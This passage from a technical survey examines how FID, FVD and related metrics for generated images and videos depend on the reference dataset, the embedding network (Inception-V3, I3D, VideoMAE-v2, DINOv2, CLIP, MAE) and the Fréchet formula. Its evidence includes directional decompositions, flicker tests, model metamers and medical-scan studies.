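The reference set is harder to examine because most teams inherit it from earlier benchmarks. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) varied only the reference set and one control setting, and kept the generator, network and formula the same.

Lee and Pak varied the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, using eight settings from 15 to 50. More steps reduce the numerical error in each image. At each setting, they generated one image for each caption in the reference set and measured quality with ImageReward, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. On COCO, ImageReward scores generally improved as they added steps, but FID got worse.

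Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, show the same reversal for guidance strength, but a loss of variety may justify the worse FID in that case, as it did for guided DiT. The number of steps is a cleaner test, since extra steps aren't meant to trade variety for quality. The evidence that the images looked better is indirect, because neither team asked people to rate them and ImageReward also measures how well an image fits its caption.

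### Splitting the distance into directions

Lee and Kim wanted to know what had changed in the features while FID rose. Their method relies on the geometric meaning of the Fréchet distance, which is the average squared distance between paired points of two Gaussian clouds. For each reference point $x$, there is a formula for its partner $T(x)$ in the generated cloud:

$$T(x) = \mu_g + A(x - \mu_r)$$

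The matrix $A$ stretches and turns the reference cloud until it has the generated cloud's covariance, and the rest of the formula moves it from one mean to the other. The arrow between $x$ and $T(x)$ has 2,048 components. For any direction $w$ of length 1, the directional Fréchet distance is the average squared length of the arrows along that direction:

$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^{\top}(x - T(x))\right)^2\right]$$

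By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared components along perpendicular directions. So the directional distances add up to the total distance, $\mathrm{FD} = \sum_k \mathrm{FD}(w_k)$, for any complete set of perpendicular directions.

In an invented example with only two features and equal covariances, the means differ by 3 in the first feature and by 1 in the second. The Fréchet distance is $9 + 1 = 10$. The first feature accounts for 90% of this distance, whereas the direction from one mean to the other accounts for all of it. Lee and Kim choose directions in the latter way, so that the first, $e_1$, accounts for as much of the distance as any single direction can, and each later one accounts for as much as possible of what remains.

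For Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 50 steps, FID against COCO was 14.6. The first direction accounted for 24.0% of it, the second for 3.8% and the third for 2.5%. If the distance were spread evenly over all 2,048 directions, each would account for about 0.05%.

### Naming a direction

A direction in pool3 is a list of 2,048 weights with no obvious meaning. To name one, Lee and Kim wrote descriptions of 24 photographic concepts, each with two opposite poles, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. They used CLIP to find the 10% of COCO photographs closest to each pole. The difference between the two groups' average Inception features gives the concept's direction in pool3. They then expressed $e_1$ as a combination of a few concept directions, using a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero.

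Simplicity of composition had the largest weight in $e_1$, at 0.55, followed by depth of field at 0.12. The combination matched $e_1$ with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 is a perfect match). Along this direction, the average generated image lay 0.69 standard deviations from the average COCO photograph, towards simple pictures of a single subject. The second direction was a looser mixture of brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor settings. None of the 24 concepts fitted the third direction. ImageNet's classes did to some extent, and most of the matching classes were foods, such as mashed potato and burrito.

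To see what drove the rise in FID, Lee and Kim kept the 50-step directions fixed and recalculated each one's contribution at every number of steps. The first direction, $e_1$, accounted for 66% of the rise, the second for 3% and the third for 2%. As the number of steps increased from 15 to 50, the generated images moved from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations towards the simple end.

The label "simplicity of composition" fits these figures only roughly. Lee and Kim also measured the direction for the simplicity concept itself, which they had built without looking at the generated images. It accounted for 10.9% of FID and 39% of the rise, about half as much as $e_1$. The rest of $e_1$'s share comes from other average differences between the two sets.

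The large share carried by a single direction is also less surprising than it seems, because $e_1$ is almost exactly the line between the two means (cosine 0.99) and the difference in means supplies 85% of that share. Two means always differ along one line, even if many unrelated changes in content cause the difference. The more informative findings are that this line resembles a recognisable concept and that extra steps pushed the images further along it.

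FID worked correctly here. Stable Diffusion received COCO's own captions and drew simpler scenes than the photographs those captions describe. This is a real difference between the sets, so a distance between distributions should increase with it. It is a mistake to read the distance from COCO as a measure of how good each image looks.

Part of FID improved with more steps, even though the total rose. The contribution from the first 440 or so directions rose by 1.62 times as much as the total, and the contribution from the remaining 1,600 fell by the difference. That fall came from a narrowing of about 1.5% in the spread of the generated features. Removing numerical error from the images might have caused the narrowing, but Lee and Kim did not test this.

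### The same generator with six reference sets

Lee and Pak ran the same series of steps against six reference sets. In the table, density is the average of $-\log d$, where $d$ is the distance from an image's embedding to its 80th-nearest neighbour, so values closer to zero mean a tighter cluster. Effective rank estimates how many directions the embeddings spread over. The last two columns give the share of the variation in FID that precision or recall alone accounts for.

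| Reference set | FID with more steps | Density | Effective rank | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (celebrity faces) | Improves | −2.36 | 1220 | 95.1% | 0.1% |
| FFHQ (portraits) | Improves | −2.48 | 1243 | 98.9% | 67.2% |
| MJHQ-30K (Midjourney images) | Almost flat | −2.74 | 1341 | 73.4% | 2.5% |
| COCO | Worsens | −2.67 | 1337 | 67.6% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet | Worsens | −2.68 | 1431 | 69.0% | 94.9% |
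| Flickr30K (captioned photographs) | Worsens | −2.80 | 1341 | 31.4% | 85.0% |

The same change to the same generator improved FID on both sets of faces and worsened it on three sets of varied photographs. FID followed precision more closely on the faces and recall more closely on the varied photographs. Lee and Pak conclude that FID depends on how concentrated the reference set is. In their statistical model, density explains 70.7% of the differences between the sets in how FID responds to extra steps.

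The table supports this explanation less than the 70.7% suggests. MJHQ-30K is less dense than COCO and has the same effective rank as Flickr30K, yet its FID barely changed. The pattern is mostly a difference between the two face sets and the other four, and these two groups also differ in content. Lee and Pak acknowledge that six sets and one generator are a small sample, and that Stable Diffusion may be better at some of these subjects than at others.

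Lee and Kim's analysis of the same six sets suggests that content is the cause instead. They found that extra steps moved the average generated image in a similar direction on all six, with cosines of 0.52 to 0.88 between the movements. Along the references' leading directions, this movement was away from the references on COCO, Flickr30K, ImageNet and MJHQ-30K, and towards them on the two face sets. This makes sense if the movement is generally towards simpler compositions, because portraits usually have simple compositions. However, they named the directions in detail only for COCO. The fall in the lesser directions was similar on all six sets, so whether FID rose depended on the leading ones.

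Replacing either Inception-V3 or the Fréchet formula doesn't remove the dependence on the reference set. Lee and Pak repeated their analysis with KID and FD-DINOv2, and with both, the effect of extra steps still differed significantly between reference sets. Density explained 76.3% of the difference for KID and 82.7% for FD-DINOv2, more than it did for FID. These tests establish that the effect varies, but not that extra steps also worsen FD-DINOv2 on COCO.

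Lee and Kim's decomposition gives a more specific reason to expect problems with DINOv2, which responds to the difference in content at least as strongly as Inception-V3 does. In DINOv2's features, the leading direction for COCO accounted for 14.0% of the distance and again matched simplicity of composition best, though with a cosine of only 0.41. The generated images lay 2.2 standard deviations towards the simple end, compared with 0.69 in Inception-V3's features.

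### Flicker in video

Video offers a clearer test of whether the network is at fault. The usual score for generated video, the Fréchet video distance (FVD), applies the FID formula to features from I3D. This network extends an early version of Inception to video and was trained to classify human actions on the Kinetics-400 dataset. Critics suspected that FVD measures the quality of individual frames and is largely insensitive to how they fit together.

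Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* by damaging real videos in two ways. In one version, they warped or blurred every frame of a clip identically. In the other, the damage was equally strong but followed a new random pattern in each frame, so the picture wobbled and flickered. Ordinary FID on single frames differed by at most 1.1% between the versions, which confirms that the frames were about equally bad.

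The flicker raised FVD by only 3.6% on a dataset of talking faces, by 14% to 18.2% on four other datasets, and by 35.7% on time-lapse videos of the sky. In one example, the flickering version had a lower FVD (310.52) than the steady version (317.10), although the flicker is obvious to a viewer. The damage in each frame was slightly milder in the flickering version.

Ge and colleagues then replaced I3D with VideoMAE-v2 and kept the formula and the reference videos. VideoMAE-v2 learns by filling in hidden parts of a video, according to *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (2025), which reuses their distortions. With random warping, the flicker raised the VideoMAE-v2 score five times as much as the I3D score. When Lee and Kim rebuilt the test with motion blur in 2026, the flickering videos scored 1.07 to 1.41 times as high as the steady ones with I3D, depending on the strength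 of the blur, and 2.77 to 3.63 times as high with VideoMAE-v2.

The cause seems to be what each network was trained to do. A classifier can recognise "playing saxophone" from a single frame that contains a saxophone, so it has little need to follow the player's movements. To isolate this factor, Ge and colleagues compared two networks of similar size, both trained on Kinetics-400, one to predict the labels and the other to fill in hidden parts of the videos. Switching from the first to the second accounted for most of the improvement.

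The effect of training on labels, however, depends on whether the task requires the network to use motion. VideoMAE-v2 was at least three times as sensitive to flicker after further training on labelled videos that differ mainly in their motion as it was after further training on ordinary action labels. Kabra and Balakrishnan's results for faces fit this pattern, since the network trained to tell people apart responded to a blurred nose and the one trained to classify age and gender did not.

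### Scoring videos that don't move

Ge and colleagues also adapted the selection experiment that had lowered FID without changing any images. They took 16,384 generated videos and froze each one by repeating its first frame 16 times. They then selected 2,048 of the frozen videos to make FVD as low as possible, with a separate selection for each network. The table shows the results for DIGAN, a video GAN, on the sky films.

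| Videos | FVD with I3D | FVD with VideoMAE-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, with motion | 157.13 | 174.79 |
| Frozen, random selection | 230.64 | 408.17 |
| Frozen, best selection | 115.55 | 362.84 |

A well-chosen set of frozen videos, each showing a single still picture, got a lower (better) I3D score than the moving videos. Across ten combinations of generator and dataset, selecting frozen videos lowered the I3D score by 31.6% to 54.8%, but the VideoMAE-v2 score by only 4.8% to 13.0%.

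Ge and colleagues ran the reverse test missing from the original image experiment by selecting videos for both networks. They found a large difference, so scores are easier to lower with some embeddings than with others. Part of the difference may arise simply because VideoMAE-v2 produces 1,408 numbers per video, which are harder to match than I3D's 400. The gap was smaller for ordinary moving videos, where selection lowered the scores by 40% to 70% with I3D and by 25% to 60% with VideoMAE-v2.

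The choice of network also changed the ranking of two real generators. StyleGAN-V produces natural motion in 128-frame videos of the sky, while a variant of it produces repeated patterns. The variant scored better than StyleGAN-V with I3D (172.71 against 190.82, where lower is better) but much worse with VideoMAE-v2 (616.74 against 332.80), which matches what viewers see.

Lee and Kim used their decomposition to examine why I3D responds so weakly. They identified the direction most affected by the damage within frames and the direction most affected by the added flicker. For videos with flicker and moderate motion blur, the frame-damage direction accounted for 32.5% of the I3D distance and the flicker direction for 2.3%. With VideoMAE-v2, the shares were 6.1% and 47.0%.

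The difference was smaller for videos from ModelScope, a text-to-video generator. Measured along the ten leading directions of each kind, frame damage accounted for about twice as much of the I3D distance as flicker did, while the two had equal shares of the VideoMAE-v2 distance. Together they accounted for only 18% to 38% of the distance, so most of this generator's errors were of some other kind.

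### What a new network can repair

A new network can help when a visible defect barely changes the old network's features. Flicker is the clearest example. The blurred eyes that Inception-V3 missed are probably another, since CLIP responded to them clearly. A new network also helped on bedroom images, where Stein and colleagues changed only the network and DINOv2's results matched people's judgments much more closely.

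The replacement network has to suit the defect, though. In *Beyond FVD*, Luo, Favero and colleagues (2024) combined several video networks with several distances and found that the choice of network affected the results more than the choice of distance. They compared test videos with training videos from the same source, then blurred the test videos slightly, by a different amount in each frame. FVD, which uses I3D, improved from 64.7 to 60.4. VideoMAE-v2 without further training also placed the blurred videos closer to the training videos than it placed the clean ones. VideoMAE-v2 therefore corrects I3D's weakness on flicker but not on slight blur. A kernel distance on V-JEPA, a network that learns to predict hidden parts of a video in an abstract form, rose from 0.411 to 0.627, as it should.

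Changing the network cannot recover information that the formula discards. Chen, who designed ZID, proved that any score based only on means and covariances gives zero for some pairs of different distributions, whatever the embedding. He reproduced the problem with features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. A new network also cannot recover fine detail lost in resizing unless it accepts larger images. Ge and colleagues point out that VideoMAE-v2, like I3D, needs videos reduced to a size such as 224×224 pixels.

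A new network also can't correct an unsuitable reference set. If Stable Diffusion's pictures are simpler than COCO's photographs, the embeddings of a network that represents composition well will reflect the difference, and better-drawn objects may not outweigh it. Lee and Pak recommend concentrated reference sets such as FFHQ, where FID improved along with ImageReward. But FFHQ contains faces, and on faces Inception-V3 barely responds to blurred eyes, and Projected FastGAN's distorted portraits received a good FID. Moving from COCO to FFHQ therefore reduces the problem with the reference set but makes the network's weakness more important.

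## Other embedding spaces and what each one misses

Any training task leads a network to keep some differences between images and discard others. Replacing Inception-V3 therefore corrects some of its weaknesses but introduces new ones, which depend largely on the new network's training task.

### How training removes a difference

Suppose researchers train a network to give the same output for a sharp photograph and a blurred copy of it. In an invented example, the embedding has only two numbers: $c$ for the content and $ws$ for the sharpness. The value of $s$ is 1 for the sharp copy and 0 for the blurred one, and $w$ is a weight that training can change. The squared distance between the two embeddings is

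$$(c - c)^2 + (w \cdot 1 - w \cdot 0)^2 = w^2$$

Training reduces this distance by pushing $w$ towards zero. If $w$ ends up at 0.01, a generator whose images are all blurred but otherwise perfect gets a Fréchet distance of only 0.0001. A network trained to fill in hidden parts of photographs makes larger errors if its features don't record whether the visible parts are sharp, so its training keeps $w$ well above zero.

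Real networks use both kinds of task. SimCLRv2 trains on pairs of heavily altered copies of the same photograph, pulling the embeddings of each pair together and pushing those of different photographs apart. MAE reconstructs hidden patches of an image, and data2vec predicts the full image's embedding from a partly hidden version.

Stein and colleagues compared these networks with human judgements from the BAPPS dataset, in which people saw a small patch of an image with two damaged copies and chose the copy that looked more like the original. The damage included noise, blur, compression and errors from networks that colourise or enlarge pictures. Distances in SimCLRv2's embedding agreed least with people's choices, and those in MAE's and data2vec's agreed most, as we would expect from the blur example. The networks also differ in design, so the training task may not explain the whole gap.

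Training rarely removes a difference completely. Many networks compare the copies only after passing their features through another small network, called a projection head. Scores usually use the features from before the projection head, as *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) does, and these features can retain some information about blur.

### Earlier layers and random weights

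The simplest alternative keeps Inception-V3 but takes features from an earlier layer. Nash and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as spatial FID, or sFID. It applies the Fréchet formula to 17×17 feature maps from the middle of the network. The usual implementation keeps seven of these maps, so each image yields 17×17×7 = 2,023 numbers, about as many as pool3. Because sFID doesn't average over positions, it can detect a misplaced eye. But its features still come from a network trained on ImageNet classes, and seven maps are a small part of the layer's output.

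Although sFID keeps spatial positions, Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between it and the human error rate on any dataset except CIFAR10.

FID and sFID can also be best at different settings of the same generator. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* multiplies a model's predicted change at each sampling step by a constant. FID was best at a larger constant than sFID was, and the larger constant raised precision but lowered recall. The paper includes no human ratings of the images, so it is unclear which setting makes them look better.

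Another proposal is to use a network with random weights, mainly for images that look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Because it is untrained, such a network hasn't learned to discard information about blur or faces, but it also hasn't learned to emphasise what people notice. Slightly changing the brightness of the whole image can change its features more than a malformed eye does, because it alters many more pixels. Stein and colleagues did not include a random network in their comparison with human judgements.

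### Sensitivity maps for other networks

Stein and colleagues applied the sensitivity maps that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had developed for FID to eight networks, using portraits, bedrooms and ImageNet pictures.

| Network | Training task | What the maps highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 and ConvNeXt | Name the object in a photograph | The object that matches the most probable class |
| SwAV | Put two altered views of a photograph in the same cluster | Much the same areas as the classifiers |
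| SimCLRv2 | Match two heavily altered views of a photograph | Some areas, often without the important features |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | A few main objects, such as a bed, or the eyes and lips |
| DINOv2 | Match embeddings of two views and fill in hidden parts of an embedding | The structure of the whole image, with emphasis on important objects |
| MAE and data2vec | Fill in hidden parts of an image or its embedding | Textures and shapes across the image |

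Inception-V3's maps covered only part of the scene even on ImageNet, and ConvNeXt's were similar.

The maps are only a rough guide. Both bright yellow and deep blue can mark an influential area, and Stein and colleagues reversed the colours for four networks because the result seemed to make more sense. Many of the maps use real photographs in place of the generated set. This prevents one generator's errors from shaping the map, but it leaves very small gradients because the two sets have nearly the same statistics.

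### SwAV and CLIP

In 2021, Morozov, Voynov and Babenko recommended SwAV, then one of the best networks trained without labels, for evaluating GANs. SwAV sorts ImageNet photographs into clusters and learns to put different views of a photograph in the same cluster. A cluster works much like an unnamed class, which may be why SwAV's maps resemble those of the classifiers. The similarity between clusters and classes would also help explain why SwAV, like Inception-V3, barely responded when Kabra and Balakrishnan blurred the eyes in portraits.

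CLIP was attractive because captions describe far more kinds of object than the 1,000 classes Inception-V3 was trained on. Its first version was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. On portraits, CLIP's maps highlight facial features that Inception-V3's maps mostly leave out. Stein and colleagues suspect that CLIP concentrates on main objects because captions rarely describe textures or fine details.

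Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, used 1,521 works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington to test how much CLIP captures beyond a picture's subject. The CLIP version used in CMMD ranked the correct description first for 81.4% of the works but the correct style first for only 45.7%, although there were far fewer styles than descriptions. Many of the style errors were between related styles, such as Impressionism and Post-Impressionism.

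They also used 953 paintings by 12 image generators, for which an earlier survey had recorded the deformations that people noticed. CLIP's embeddings did not account for these defects, which is direct evidence of a blind spot. But the images imitate historical paintings, in which a distorted figure can be part of the style, so the result may be different for photographs.

*Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) reports that oversaturated or high-contrast images can get a higher CLIP score, which is meant to measure how well an image matches its prompt, even when they match the prompt less well. CMMD and FD-CLIP are different measures, but they use the same image features as the CLIP score.

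### MAE, DINOv2 and DreamSim

MAE is attractive for finding defects because its task depends on texture and local shape, but it separates images poorly by content. In its features, 100 real ImageNet photographs of one class have an average Vendi score of only 1.10, meaning they count as about 1.10 distinct images, and the repetitive version of DiT-XL/2 scores 1.07. These scores are close to those for images shrunk to 32×32 pixels and compared without a network, which are 1.09 for both sets. DINOv2's features showed the lost variety much more clearly.

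MAE's features may contain information about content despite their low Vendi scores. If all embeddings share a large common part, every pair counts as similar and the score is low, even when the remaining parts differ. Other scores could still detect those differences. MAE was also one of the networks whose Fréchet distance agreed best with the human error rate.

DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, about a hundred times as many as are in ImageNet's training set. It passes different views of an image through two networks and learns to predict one embedding from the other. It also learns to fill in hidden parts of an embedding. Training on both tasks may explain why its maps cover the main objects and the rest of the scene. Stein and colleagues recommend it for this balanced coverage and for its agreement with people's judgments.

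DINOv2 comes in four sizes, and on ImageNet the smallest agreed with human judgement less well than the other three. The large version, ViT-L/14, took about 15 minutes to process 50,000 images on one graphics card, and the giant version took about 85 minutes. FD-DINOv2 also needs fewer images than FID. Its relative error with 20,000 images was about the same as FID's with 50,000.

DreamSim combines DINO with two versions of CLIP, each adjusted to match human judgements of which images look alike. It was designed to measure similarity rather than quality. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes it as sensitive to layout, pose and content, whereas LPIPS, an older measure of similarity, mainly reflects colour and texture.

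DreamSim and LPIPS can disagree. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* measured the variety among images made from the same prompt. For three generators, its sampling method increased variety by 4% to 18% according to DreamSim but changed it by no more than 2% according to LPIPS. A malformed hand in an otherwise identical picture doesn't change the layout or content much, so the DreamSim distance between the two pictures may be small.

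### Small defects in CLIP and DINO features

CLIP responded clearly to the heavy blur that Kabra and Balakrishnan applied to the eyes in portraits, but not to the defects in the generated paintings. One possible reason is that the blur removes an eye altogether, while a malformed eye is still recognisable as an eye.

The DINO networks do not learn from captions, but small changes to an image may still have little effect on their embeddings. *MADI* (2025), a paper on image editing, reports that DINO similarity between the original and edited pictures is typically very high when an edit affects only one region. High similarity is partly correct, because most of the picture is unchanged, but a generated portrait with one bad hand would also have an embedding close to that of the same portrait with a good hand.

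Resizing makes this worse for large images. *Unifying Distributional Training* resizes images to 256 pixels for DINOv2 and 299 for Inception-V3. For a 1024-pixel image, this merges 16 pixels into one for DINOv2 and about 12 for Inception-V3. Switching from Inception-V3 to DINOv2 at these sizes therefore loses slightly more fine detail.

The features nevertheless contain information that helps detect generated images. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) trained a detector on features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Its accuracy changed little after resizing or JPEG compression, and fell noticeably only under strong blur or noise. This suggests the detector relies on more than fine pixel patterns.

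*Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* (2025) at first got better results with DINOv2 than with CLIP, and suggests that training on captions makes CLIP's embeddings capture meaning instead of subtle visual differences. But CLIP did about as well as DINOv2 when its embeddings were compared differently, so much of the gap came from how the method used the embeddings rather than from information missing from them.

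Even if a detector can find defects using an embedding, the Fréchet distance in that embedding may not be sensitive to them. A detector can learn to use the one direction that separates real from generated images, while the Fréchet distance adds up the differences in all directions. A difference of 0.1 between the means in one direction is squared, so it adds only 0.01 to the distance, even if a detector could identify every bad hand from that direction alone.

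A more direct approach is to search for the defects. *Unified Backbone Refinement* uses HADM-L, a network that draws boxes around implausible body parts, such as six-fingered hands or unnaturally bent joints. Its training included normal pictures of people, which helps keep false alarms low. HADM-L can find only the kinds of defects it has learned, so it can supplement a general score but not replace one.

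### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

A network can also treat a meaningless image as equivalent to a photograph. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for such images, which they call model metamers. They recorded a network's response $f(x_0)$ to a natural image $x_0$ at a chosen layer. Then they started from random noise $x$ and adjusted its pixels to minimise

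$$\frac{\lVert f(x) - f(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert f(x_0)\rVert}$$

The network stayed fixed. A metamer qualified only if the network gave it the same label as the original and responded to the two images far more similarly than it did to two random photographs.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They often sorted metamers from early layers correctly, but for the latest layers their accuracy fell almost to chance with all ten image classifiers in the two main experiments, and many of the pictures looked like noise. Metamers of networks trained without labels were also hard to recognise.

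These images are harder to detect than Chen's noise images, which ZID could separate from photographs because their individual embeddings still differed. If a generator produced a close metamer of every reference photograph, each metamer's embedding would closely match its photograph's. FID, KID, precision and ZID would then all be close to their ideal values, because no metric can detect a difference that is missing from the embeddings it uses.

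*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises Feather and colleagues' attempts to make the metamers more recognisable. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images slightly altered to fool it, helped most, but no method closed the gap with human perception.

Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers that people couldn't recognise. This suggests that each network discards some differences that its task doesn't require it to discard, and that these vary between networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched images to several networks at once, and the results could look natural and be recognisable even for late layers. This supports combining several networks in a score, as FDr6 does, although the networks could still all miss the same defects.

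The noisy appearance of metamers also depends on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched without gradients for images that leave a network's response unchanged. For late layers of standard networks, other networks classified these images far more accurately than they classified metamers. Metamers therefore show how badly an embedding can fail, but they don't show what a generator trained on photographs is likely to produce.

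### Adding weather to street photographs

In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used six programs to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 photographs taken from a car on clear days. A jury of three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, accepted an edit if the weather looked convincing and the scene was otherwise unchanged.

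The researchers also measured how close each edited image was to real photographs of the same weather. With $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ the mean and covariance of the embeddings for weather type $k$, they calculated

$$d_k(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}(x-\mu_k)}$$

and subtracted the corresponding distance to all the bad-weather photographs together. Lower values mean that the image is closer to the intended weather. The table shows the results for five of the programs.

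| Editing program | Accepted by the jury | Distance in CLIP features |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 94.8% | 53.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.2% | 57.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 85.8% | 46.5 |
| Flux Kontext | 62.6% | 99.9 |
| imgaug (fixed rules, no generator) | 26.3% | 201.5 |

OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 came closest to real weather in CLIP's features but only third with the jury.

The jury and the CLIP distance measured different things, so their disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that CLIP failed. About 74% of the jury's rejections of GPT-Image-1's edits were only for changing the scene, for example by altering objects. The CLIP distance can't penalise such changes because it doesn't compare an edit with its original. Without these rejections, the jury would have accepted about 96% of GPT-Image-1's edits and 98% of Qwen's, a gap of 2 percentage points instead of 9. The distances are also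 uncertain because they rely on a large covariance matrix estimated from fewer than 900 real photographs per weather type.

The night scenes are stronger evidence against the embeddings. Every program's night images were at least 65 times as far from real night photographs as other real night photographs were, yet the jury accepted 95.8% of Qwen's and Gemini's night images. Ruck and colleagues suspect that overall colour and brightness dominate both CLIP's and DINOv3's features, so that plausible headlights and street lamps have little effect on them. No people rated the images, and the jury members often disagreed with each other. The jury also rejected 8.3% of the real snow photographs.

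### Features for faces and medical scans

For images of faces, Kabra and Balakrishnan's results support using a specialised network only if it was trained to recognise individuals. Such a network must match photographs of one person taken in different light or with different hairstyles, so its training encourages it to discard those differences. This is consistent with its weak response to blurred hair, and it could miss unnatural lighting for the same reason.

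For medical scans, training the embedding network on medical images made the scores worse. *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (Woodland, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) trained 16 StyleGAN2 generators, one for each combination of four image collections (chest X-rays, liver CT, brain MRI and heart MRI) and four training variants. Five specialists with medical degrees judged 20 images per generator, half of them real.

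They computed Fréchet distances with four network designs, each trained once on ImageNet and once on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million medical scans. They divided each distance by the distance between two random halves of the real images. The table gives the results for liver scans with Inception-V3.

| StyleGAN2 training | Generated scans judged real | Distance, trained on ImageNet | Distance, trained on RadImageNet |
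|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20% | 1.48 | 3.67 |
| ADA | 24% | 1.24 | 1.89 |
| APA | 10% | 1.37 | 2.22 |
| DiffAugment | 34% | 0.78 | 4.67 |

ADA, APA and DiffAugment are ways of training a GAN with limited data. The specialists found DiffAugment's scans the most convincing. These scans also ranked first with the ImageNet version of Inception-V3, but last with the RadImageNet version, although RadImageNet contains about 300,000 CT scans. For chest X-rays, the ImageNet networks gave the four generators the same ranking as the radiologists did. With the RadImageNet version of Inception-V3, the standard generator ranked first, although a radiologist had seen obviously distorted anatomy in its images.

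Woodland and colleagues suggest that networks trained to find disease focus too much on small regions to be suitable for evaluating a whole image. RadImageNet's images also come from a single radiology facility and include no chest X-rays or moving heart scans, so they may not represent other hospitals' images well.

There is little human evidence for any one generator. Five specialists each judged ten of its generated scans, so 34% means 17 of 50 judgements and 24% means 12. Across all 16 generators, the distance computed with an ImageNet-trained SwAV had a correlation of 0.475 with the specialists' ratings. Woodland and colleagues call this significant, but the p-value of 0.064 is above their threshold of 0.05. The results are a good reason not to trust RadImageNet features until they are tested further, but they do not show that SwAV gives a reliable score for medical images.

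### Choosing a score in 2026

Many papers now report a second distance beside FID. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) adds FD-DINOv2, citing its better agreement with human judgments. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) uses DINOv2 for nearly all its scores and includes FID mainly for comparison with other work. Stein and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to medical images, so using DINOv2 for skin lesions still needs testing against dermatologists' judgments.

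FD-DINOv2 also has several versions, whose values are not interchangeable. *GPIC* (2026) found that the values change with the size of the network and with whether it has register tokens, which are extra inputs that do not correspond to any part of the image. For the small, base and large sizes, the versions with registers gave lower distances. The versions still evaluated generators in broadly consistent ways. *GPIC* uses the large version without registers, following earlier work.

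A better network also doesn't fix the formula's weaknesses. Vashist and colleagues found that Priming-L, a single-pass generator, scores better than DiT-XL/2 on FD-DINOv2. On their own method, which measures distances between nearest neighbours, DiT-XL/2 scores better for both fidelity (58.00 against 60.66) and coverage (53.91 against 54.09), where lower is better. The difference in coverage is very small, and without human votes it isn't certain that the FD-DINOv2 ranking is wrong.

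Choosing a score is hardest when a generator already uses one of the common networks. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion* tests three such generators. For SeFi-Image, which works partly in DINOv2's features, the paper treats the CLIP-based CMMD as the more independent score. SVG-T2I uses DINOv3, a close relative of DINOv2, so CLIP is the better check there too. Scale-RAE uses SigLIP-2, which was trained on captions as CLIP was, so FD-DINOv2 is more independent.

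*Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) trained generators with features derived from different networks, including Inception-V3 and DINOv3, and scored them with CLIP and DINOv2. Among the versions trained with features from pre-trained image networks, the one based on Inception-V3 was the weakest on every measure except density in DINOv2's features. The paper considers only CLIP a strictly independent check, because DINOv2 belongs to the same family as DINOv3.

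*Unifying Distributional Training* sets some networks aside for evaluation in advance. It trains its generator with SigLIP2, Inception-V3 and MAE and, like Gao and colleagues, also reports an average over only ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. However, CLIP and SigLIP2 both learned from captions, so they may miss some of the same defects.

Independent networks are harder to find in specialised fields. *HistoFID* (2026) computes Fréchet distances for microscope images of tissue. One generator it tests, PixCell-256, creates images from the embeddings of a pathology network called UNI. Four of the five pathology networks the paper lists, including UNI's successor UNI2-h, were trained by the same method as DINOv2. The fifth, CONCH, was trained on 1.17 million image-caption pairs, which makes it the most independent of the five for scoring PixCell-256.
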